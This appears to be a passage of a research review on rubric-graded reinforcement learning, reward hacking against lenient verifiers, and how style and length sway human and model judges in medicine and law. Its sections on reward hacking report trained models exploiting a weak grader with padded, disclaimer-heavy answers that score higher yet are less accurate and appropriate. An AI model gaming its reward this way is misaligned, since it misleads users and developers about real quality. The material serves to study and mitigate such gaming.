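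Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this on a 7B Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using about 20,000 prompts in medicine and 20,000 in science. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers against them. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the science test GPQA. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. Using one generic checklist for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

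A smaller experiment helps show where the improvement comes from. It used some HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All three rubric rows use the single overall score.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
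| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 more. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a reference alone, perhaps because the model that wrote the rubric was more capable than the one that applied it.

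GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench test, so some of the improvement on HealthBench could come from learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is better evidence that the substance of the answers improved, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* also reports gains on GPQA and two maths tests after training a Llama 3.1 8B model with rubrics based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

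### When the verifier is too generous

Some of the same Scale AI researchers later tested how far a model can exploit its verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one in both medicine and science. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The two verifiers differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning before judging helps.

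A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions. Its verdicts did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

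Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model on 300 prompts every 25 training steps. At each test, they looked at the criteria that the verifier credited but hadn't credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and all three models reject credits with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

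| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak verifier, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's score was undeserved. Late in training, there may be few real improvements left to make. A borderline criterion also counts as new each time the verifier's verdict changes from no to yes, so the rate could rise somewhat even if the model had learned no new way to exploit the verifier.

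The panel's scores are a better guide to how the answers changed. In medicine with the weak verifier, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong verifier, it ended at 31.6%. By these measures, even training with the weak verifier improved the model, but it went on too long and lost some of the gain. The decline was not visible in the weak verifier's reward, which kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

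### Three kinds of verifier error

GPT-5.4 described the error in each of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Error | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Gives credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the patient's weight and three blood results, but the answer gives only the weight |
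| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq and gets credit for explaining why the dose is small, which it never does |
| Accepts something on the same topic | 29.4% | The answer says to give bicarbonate cautiously and gets credit for recommending about 150 mEq |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the error types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers had instructions to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, yet giving partial credit was still the most common error. A stricter prompt may therefore not solve the problem.

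All three errors favour answers that mention the right subjects without stating the point that matters. For example, a verifier using a legal rubric might accept "the timing of acceptance is important here" as a statement of the postal rule. Training on such verdicts would reward answers for sounding like legal analysis, even though every criterion was about the substance.

The panel also consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. These scores support calling GPT-4o-mini the weaker verifier. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel may sometimes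 have been wrong when it rejected credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given.

### A warning signal without a panel

Running three large models at every test takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the model under training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they then measure the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it.

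In all four runs, this measure correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking roughly when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. The measure can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model's answers an average reward of 0.75 when the model could read the rubric. This was about twice the best score the model reached after training with the weak verifier, when it answered without seeing the rubric. Much of that advantage is unsurprising because many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

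### Better with the checklist, worse without it

A perfect verifier would still apply an imperfect rubric. To test the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

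Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Lee and colleagues' rubrics from Korean judgments had roughly the opposite effect, so rubrics don't always make answers broader and less accurate.

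Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the medical rubrics rewarded additions far more than they penalised faults. They used a model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned the absence of something undesirable, such as a false statement. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead.

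After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor. The answers also improved in substance, though by less. The model's score on criteria that required a specific factual statement, which made up about half the total weight, rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

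A presence criterion can also miss an error about the item it checks for. If a rubric for the contract question required only that an answer mention the postal rule, an answer that wrongly rejected the rule could still earn the credit.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to faults to see whether the decline went away. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

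The judgements without a rubric weren't neutral either. The prompt told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors rather than the error rate. An answer with one false claim out of ten would get about 5, and an answer with three out of thirty would get about 3, although their error rates are the same.

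Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The fall in factual correctness may therefore mostly reflect longer answers, not less reliable statements. The lower rating isn't unreasonable, since a patient who reads a longer answer still encounters more errors, but it is weak evidence that training made the model's medical knowledge worse.

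The decline was smaller when Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same trained model on HealthBench prompts. Completeness rose by 0.84, factual correctness fell by 0.42 and the overall rating fell by 0.24. They link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to what is absent from an answer. Those criteria can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model had been trained on the other rubrics in both cases. A more likely reason is that its answers became only 1.7 times as long on these prompts, compared with nearly 3 times as long on the others.

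### The clinical study of September 2026

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the medical result with newer models and three random seeds. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on weighted rubrics. They measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question) and appropriateness (the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on). Appropriateness includes, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

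In the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in the 8B model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, including one against referrals so wordy that they distract the user from seeking care.

In medicine, two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained 4B model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the comparisons it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. They disagreed in science, where GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged almost all of the trained answers it preferred to be padded or repetitive, so it evidently gave more weight to their extra completeness. Both judges preferred the trained model in creative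 and other writing, and by a smaller margin in general dialogue.

The reversal therefore looks well supported in medicine, but in science it depends on which model judges the answers. No doctor graded the trained models' answers. On a separate set of medical answers with doctors' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average doctor's 0.65. It did noticeably worse than doctors on criteria about complex responses.

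### Is the sum to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the scores for each criterion, because easy points can then make up for a missed decision, as in the bicarbonate example.

The researchers checked this before training by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer raised the reward by 1.1, so the last two effects are too small to matter.

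They then trained the 4B model with several changes to the reward. Each row below is an average over three seeds, except the one for the untrained model.

| Training in medicine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
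| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping keeps the wording of the criteria but gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric put the dose, the reason for partial correction and the risk of overcorrection in one group with a weight of 10, the formula and the calculation in a second with a weight of 8, and the blood results and their meaning in a third with a weight of 5. The short answer would still get 18/23, or 0.78, but the long answer with the wrong dose would drop to 13/23, or 0.57.

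To make protocol-level rubrics, a model rewrites a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria as two to five broad requirements based on the stages of a clinical consultation. Each requirement ends with a condition that makes an answer fail it, such as delaying urgent care. These rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and coverage also rose.

Asking the verifier for one overall score recovered almost as much without rewriting the criteria, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential in medicine. Rewriting mattered more in science, where protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost on a different measure of appropriateness, while the methods that left the criteria unchanged recovered at most 3.2.

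The result from adding one criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation more than the researchers acknowledge. The researchers kept the ordinary sum and added a requirement that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. That recovered 8.2 points, nearly as many as grouping. They don't count it as part of their method because the criterion covers almost the same things as the doctors' criteria used in the test. This overlap is a fair reason to discount the size of the gain, but the result still shows that adding something the rubric lacks can help even with a sum. Both problems probably contribute, since combining the two remedies worked better than either alone.

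Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but barely changed their appropriateness, so length doesn't fully explain the drop in appropriateness. The strong KL penalty reversed most of that drop, but mainly by limiting how much training changed the model.

No version of the rubric reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Imitation training did better. The researchers trained the 4B model to imitate released answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as with protocol-level rubrics. Choosing among a few finished answers gives a model less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, though the quality of the released answers may also explain the result. Imitation training worsened other results, including the 8B model's GPQA-Diamond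 score, which fell 12 points.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep the model from relying on any single trick, since the criterion that rewards it is often missing.

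Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points before dropout, one because of a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for the answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

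The Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded them on separate tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8B model.

| Subject and dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
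| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would have had a better model than one who used dropout and kept going. But finding that moment takes a reliable outside check, and Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is therefore still useful when a developer can't afford frequent checks. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because if only one was dropped, a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick.

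Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers had the opposite effect. In medicine, it lowered the later average to 27.0, below the result with no change. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

Claude graded these answers against rubrics, so the gains from dropout show better resistance to a lenient verifier, but not whether dropout helps with faults that no criterion covers, such as placing an urgent referral 2,000 characters into the answer.

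## Law professors choosing between colleagues' answers and a model's

Law professors can spot a wrong rule in a first-year contracts answer without a rubric, so their preferences should depend more on substance than lay raters' do. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors chose between answers by their colleagues and answers by two Google systems, without being told who had written which. They preferred the systems' answers about three times out of four. The researchers then tried to find out how much of that preference came from form.

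### Short answers to students' questions

The professors teach contract law at fourteen American law schools and use the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, with an answer to each, and the researchers selected forty of the questions. Ten were about a case or statute, ten about a doctrine, ten about a hypothetical set of facts, and ten about the policy behind a rule. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway there.

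Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. The instructions allowed about three minutes of writing per answer and discouraged research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM each answered all forty questions. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but looks up passages in the casebook. The researchers told both systems to be brief, avoid bullet points and not sound as if they had done research. They set a length of 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the answer needed it.

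In the August 2025 comparisons, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. They were to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but decide on their overall judgement, and they couldn't declare a tie. They made 2,918 choices, some of them between answers from two systems. In trials, each choice had taken about 45 seconds, roughly the time needed to read two 90-word answers. That leaves no time to look anything up, though someone who teaches the subject would seldom need to.

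The professors wrote their answers in a hurry, so the study doesn't compare the systems with the professors' best work. The professors appear to be co-authors, since the paper lists sixteen authors from fourteen law schools besides the Stanford team. They knew what the study was about, but hiding the source of each answer limits how much this knowledge could have influenced their choices.

### The systems' advantage

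The win rates below cover comparisons between a professor's answer and a system's. The last column shows how often judges marked an answer as low quality and harmful to student learning.

| Author | Win rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Both systems | 75.33% | 3.53% |
| Professors, average | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 2.96–51.15% | 1.00–39.75% |

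Every judge chose the systems' answers over the professors' at least 56% of the time. But the best professor did about as well as the systems and ranked between them in a Bradley–Terry analysis.

The advantage hardly varied by type of question. Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on cases and statutes, and NotebookLM's from 72.69% to 76.80% on the same types. A system that could only recite rules should have done noticeably worse on hypotheticals, which require applying a rule to new facts. However, the advantage would also be similar across question types if the professors generally liked the systems' style.

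The harm rate is the study's closest measure of substance, because a professor would probably flag an answer that gave the wrong rule. But judges could also flag an answer for being too short or confusing, and they didn't have to give a reason. The rate is the average share of an answer's judges who flagged it, so the 12.06% rate for professors' answers doesn't mean that one in eight of them was harmful.

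Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM. It won only 40.36% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42.07% on questions that the casebook answers. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training may already have covered first-year contract law, or that the long text may have made it harder for NotebookLM to pick out the relevant passages.

### Whether the judges shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors agreed often enough to suggest a shared professional standard rather than private tastes. For each pair of answers, the researchers calculated how often two judges agreed and compared this rate with a minimum, $|1-2p|$, where $p$ is the share of judges who chose Gemini's answer. Agreement was usually well above this minimum.

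Agreement can't fall below the minimum, however the judges choose. If five judges split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%, and the minimum is 20%. Agreement exceeds the minimum whenever at least two judges are in the minority, so the excess isn't evidence of shared standards.

A better baseline is 63%, which is about how often two professors would agree if each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time but they otherwise decided independently. The professors agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. By this measure, only the policy questions show much more agreement than the shared preference for Gemini would produce. The comparison is approximate because the agreement figures cover only pairs of answers that at least two professors saw.

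Another of their analyses gives better evidence that the professors shared a standard. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a system's the more often other judges had preferred it. Professors whose own answers did well were not clearly better at recognising colleagues' strong answers. But a shared standard could include a shared taste in writing, so agreement can't show that the professors were judging substance.

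### Predicting choices from form

The usual way to adjust preferences for style is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each difference in style:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The strengths of the answers' authors, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, replace the answers' rewards. The number $z_k$ is how much more of style feature $k$ answer A has than answer B, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. A program fits the strengths and weights to the judges' choices. The difference in strengths then estimates how the authors would compare if their answers matched on every measured feature.

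Suppose an author wins 75% of comparisons. The left side of the equation is then 1.10. If the author's answers are one unit longer than their rivals' and length has a weight of 0.63, length accounts for 0.63 of that, leaving 0.47. Against answers of the same length, the author would win about 61% of the time.

Salinas and colleagues predicted choices from style alone, leaving out the strengths of the answers' authors. They used seven features based on words and sentence structure, not meaning. Clarity is the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences. Teaching support combines the rate of question marks with a measure of "scaffolding", or guidance that helps a student work through a problem. Legal anchors are apparently references to legal authority.

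| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.634 | 0.474 to 0.795 |
| Teaching support | −0.371 | −0.506 to −0.236 |
| Clarity | −0.262 | −0.391 to −0.133 |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | −0.029 to 0.148 |
| Legal anchors | −0.058 | −0.145 to 0.029 |
| Nuance in the reasoning | 0.018 | −0.061 to 0.097 |
| Structure | −0.006 | −0.115 to 0.102 |

Each weight is for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature, with length measured on a logarithmic scale. An answer that is one standard deviation longer but matches on the other features should win about 65% of the time. Length was the only feature with a significant positive weight. Answers that were easier to read or offered more teaching support won less often, and the professors did not clearly reward a confident tone.

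These weights may not reflect the professors' tastes. If Gemini wrote longer sentences than the professors but won because its legal content was better, the Flesch score would still get a negative weight, because the formula had no other way to account for Gemini's advantage. Salinas and colleagues warn against interpreting the weights as causes. They say that adding fixed effects (separate terms for groups within the data) didn't change the results, but they don't specify the groups.

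The researchers then used the weights to predict how often a system would beat a professor, and compared predicted and actual win rates across ten groups of comparisons, sorted by predicted rate. The systems consistently won more often than predicted, especially in the group where their predicted win rate based on style was lowest. This is good evidence that the seven style features don't fully explain the systems' advantage, because the weights were estimated without accounting for the authors' strengths and so already included some of the effect of other differences between systems and professors.

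The length limits may not have made the comparison fair. Salinas and colleagues based them on the reference answers that professors had submitted with their questions. About a quarter of those were shorter than 50 words, but the AI systems had instructions to write at least 50. If the professors' answers in the comparisons varied in length as much as the reference answers did, many were at a disadvantage because they were short.

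### How Arena adjusts public votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its users' votes. Unlike Salinas and colleagues, it estimates model strengths and style weights together. LMSYS introduced this method in a 2024 blog post, *Does style matter?*, to adjust the ranking for answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their total and then normalises the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the ratio is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. These weights aren't comparable with those from the professors' study, which scales differences in length another way.

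When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists could equally be a preference for length. Both a feature's weight and the models' rankings therefore depend on which features the formula includes. The table shows three models' overall ranks in August 2024, with ties allowed.

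| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had ranked surprisingly high. Adjusting the rankings for style, with the same votes, moved it from 6th to 11th overall and from 4th to 11th on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

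Arena still uses this approach. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the same four features on Arena's current website, and Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents with and without the adjustment. But the weights don't carry over automatically from one task to another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena switched its search ranking back to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

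In May 2026, Arena added two terms for votes from conversations that had begun with a single model. One corrects for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier replies. The correction for position is easy to justify, since moving an answer to the left doesn't improve its content. A correction for length is harder to interpret, because making an answer longer can improve its content.

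A style adjustment also can't correct for features it doesn't measure. A developer pursuing votes could give a model a charming tone, which none of Arena's four features measures. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Arena has ranked models separately on legal and government prompts since November 2025. Its voters are the site's users, who don't have to be lawyers, so adjusting their votes for length and layout still wouldn't show whether the winning answer stated the correct legal rule.

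### What an adjustment can miss

The advantage that remains after adjusting for style could come from better legal reasoning or from polish that nobody measured. For example, one answer to the contract question could explain the postal rule and then apply it to the dates, while another could give the dates first and leave the rule until the end. The two answers could make the same claims with almost the same words and sentence lengths, so the seven features would barely distinguish them, even if one was much easier to follow.

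There were probably many such differences in the professors' study. The professors had about three minutes to write each answer, while a language model writes fluent prose without needing time to revise. Salinas and colleagues lightly standardised typography and formatting, which wouldn't fix an awkward explanation. They also left in words of encouragement, which both the systems and the professors had used.

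Adjusting for length can also remove credit for substance. Suppose the systems' answers were longer because they more often included points such as the warning about actual notice. The formula would attribute some of the value of those points to length. It could produce the same weight for length if the extra words were repetition that the professors liked. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by changing the length of answers while keeping their content the same.

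Salinas and colleagues could have checked substance more directly by asking independent markers whether each answer stated and applied the right rule. Professors had labelled 24 of the forty questions as having a clear answer or a narrow range of acceptable ones, and every question came with a reference answer. The markers could have used both. Salinas and colleagues chose to measure preference because they think good legal answers often depend on judgement and can reach different conclusions. That is reasonable for policy questions, but less so for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer.

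The study can't show what preference training contributed, because it didn't compare either system with an earlier version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's legal knowledge could come largely from pretraining, and its ability to apply rules could come from training on checkable tasks. Google had also tuned it for teaching.

Salinas and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as a judge model to compare more systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on and off. This is the closest the paper comes to comparing a model with itself. The judge model rated Gemini significantly higher with reasoning on, which suggests that reasoning before answering improves legal answers, or at least raises a judge model's ratings of them. The comparison doesn't show whether preference training improves the reasoning.

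The systems' answers were probably better in substance as well as form, given the harm rates and the judges' expertise. A professor who prefers an answer with the wrong rule must either miss the error or decide it doesn't matter, and neither should happen often with first-year material. But the study doesn't show how much better the substance was, or whether it would still have been better if the professors had spent longer on their answers.

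### Lay readers and legal advice

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. Participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law, some written by lawyers and some by a language model. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to act on each piece of advice. Those who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice. A second experiment with 78 people had the same result.

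In one question, a neighbour who has failed to get planning permission seems to be about to knock their house down with a digger. The lawyer's advice begins with the general rule that demolition requires planning permission. The model's advice begins with a ban on unauthorised demolition in conservation areas, although the question doesn't say the house is in one. A planning lawyer would probably notice this at once, but a lay reader has no obvious reason to doubt either answer, since both cite a section of the same Act.

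Lay readers and professors both favoured the models' writing when they didn't know the source. The professors' preference is much better evidence of legal quality, because they could recognise a wrong or irrelevant rule. Lay readers' willingness to act on a model's advice suggests that they could follow it when it is wrong, but it is little evidence of how often the advice is wrong.

Comparing the two studies can't show how much expertise changes people's choices, because they used different questions and models in different countries and asked people to judge different things. Schneiders and colleagues also didn't match the lawyers' and the model's advice for length or complexity of language, so those differences may explain some of the lay readers' preference. A fairer test would give lay readers the same pairs of answers that the professors judged. If the two groups chose differently mainly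 when one answer contained a legal error, that would show what the professors' knowledge had added.

In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell a lawyer's advice from a model's and did better than chance. Removing names therefore doesn't completely hide the source. The contracts professors may also have recognised the systems' style, even though the systems had instructions to sound natural. Salinas and colleagues didn't ask them to guess who had written each answer, so we can't check whether their guesses affected their choices.

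## Practising lawyers comparing drafts when length is reversed

The contracts professors tended to choose longer answers, but a regression can't show whether they liked the length itself or the added content. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *JudgmentBench* by changing which draft was longer and asking the same practising lawyers again. The lawyers preferred the intended better draft 70% of the time before the change, but only 44% of the time after it.

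The length test was a follow-up to a larger experiment on whether lawyers judge legal work better by comparing two drafts or by scoring each draft against a rubric.

### Thirty tasks and three levels of quality

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a set of 100 commercial legal tasks with rubrics written by experts at the legal AI company Harvey. Yang and colleagues used 30 of the tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to chart the harms a witness describes in a deposition. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria.

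To compare the two methods, the researchers needed drafts whose order of quality they already knew. They couldn't take that order from lawyers' comparisons or rubric scores, because whichever method supplied it would have looked better. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang, the paper's first author, discussed using real briefs and counting how often the judge cited each side. But a judge may cite one side more because its facts are stronger, even if its brief is no better written.

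The researchers instead had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, write every draft. The prompt listed six dimensions of quality: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement (willingness to commit to a conclusion) and nuance (handling of ambiguity). The researchers set all six to the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and kept the rest of the prompt unchanged. It included instructions to use headings, numbered sections and tables and to omit generic disclaimers, so layout was probably much more uniform than in most comparisons of models.

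The model wrote 50 drafts of each task at each level. A partner at a large law firm found the differences plausible. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" drafts to "good" ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and "good" drafts to "intermediate" ones in 67, so the levels evidently overlapped a good deal, at least in GPT-5.4's judgement.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited and paid the other forty. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three against Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. They alternated between the two methods from task to task.

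### Comparisons followed the intended order more closely

The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices. In the table, a draft wins under the rubric method if its score is higher, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the draft intended to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
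| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Comparisons were more accurate on both measures and took less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rates runs from 6.7 to 18.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. People may find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to score a single draft. Experienced lawyers may also recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that nobody managed to put in the rubric. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

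The lawyers' accuracy looks very different on the two measures because of pooling. A win rate of 66.9% means that a lawyer chose the draft intended to be worse about one time in three, while a correlation of 0.908 looks almost perfect.

To calculate the correlation for each task, the researchers averaged all the rubric scores at each level and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons. They then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have swapped places and −1 if the order is completely reversed. It averages zero for random orders.

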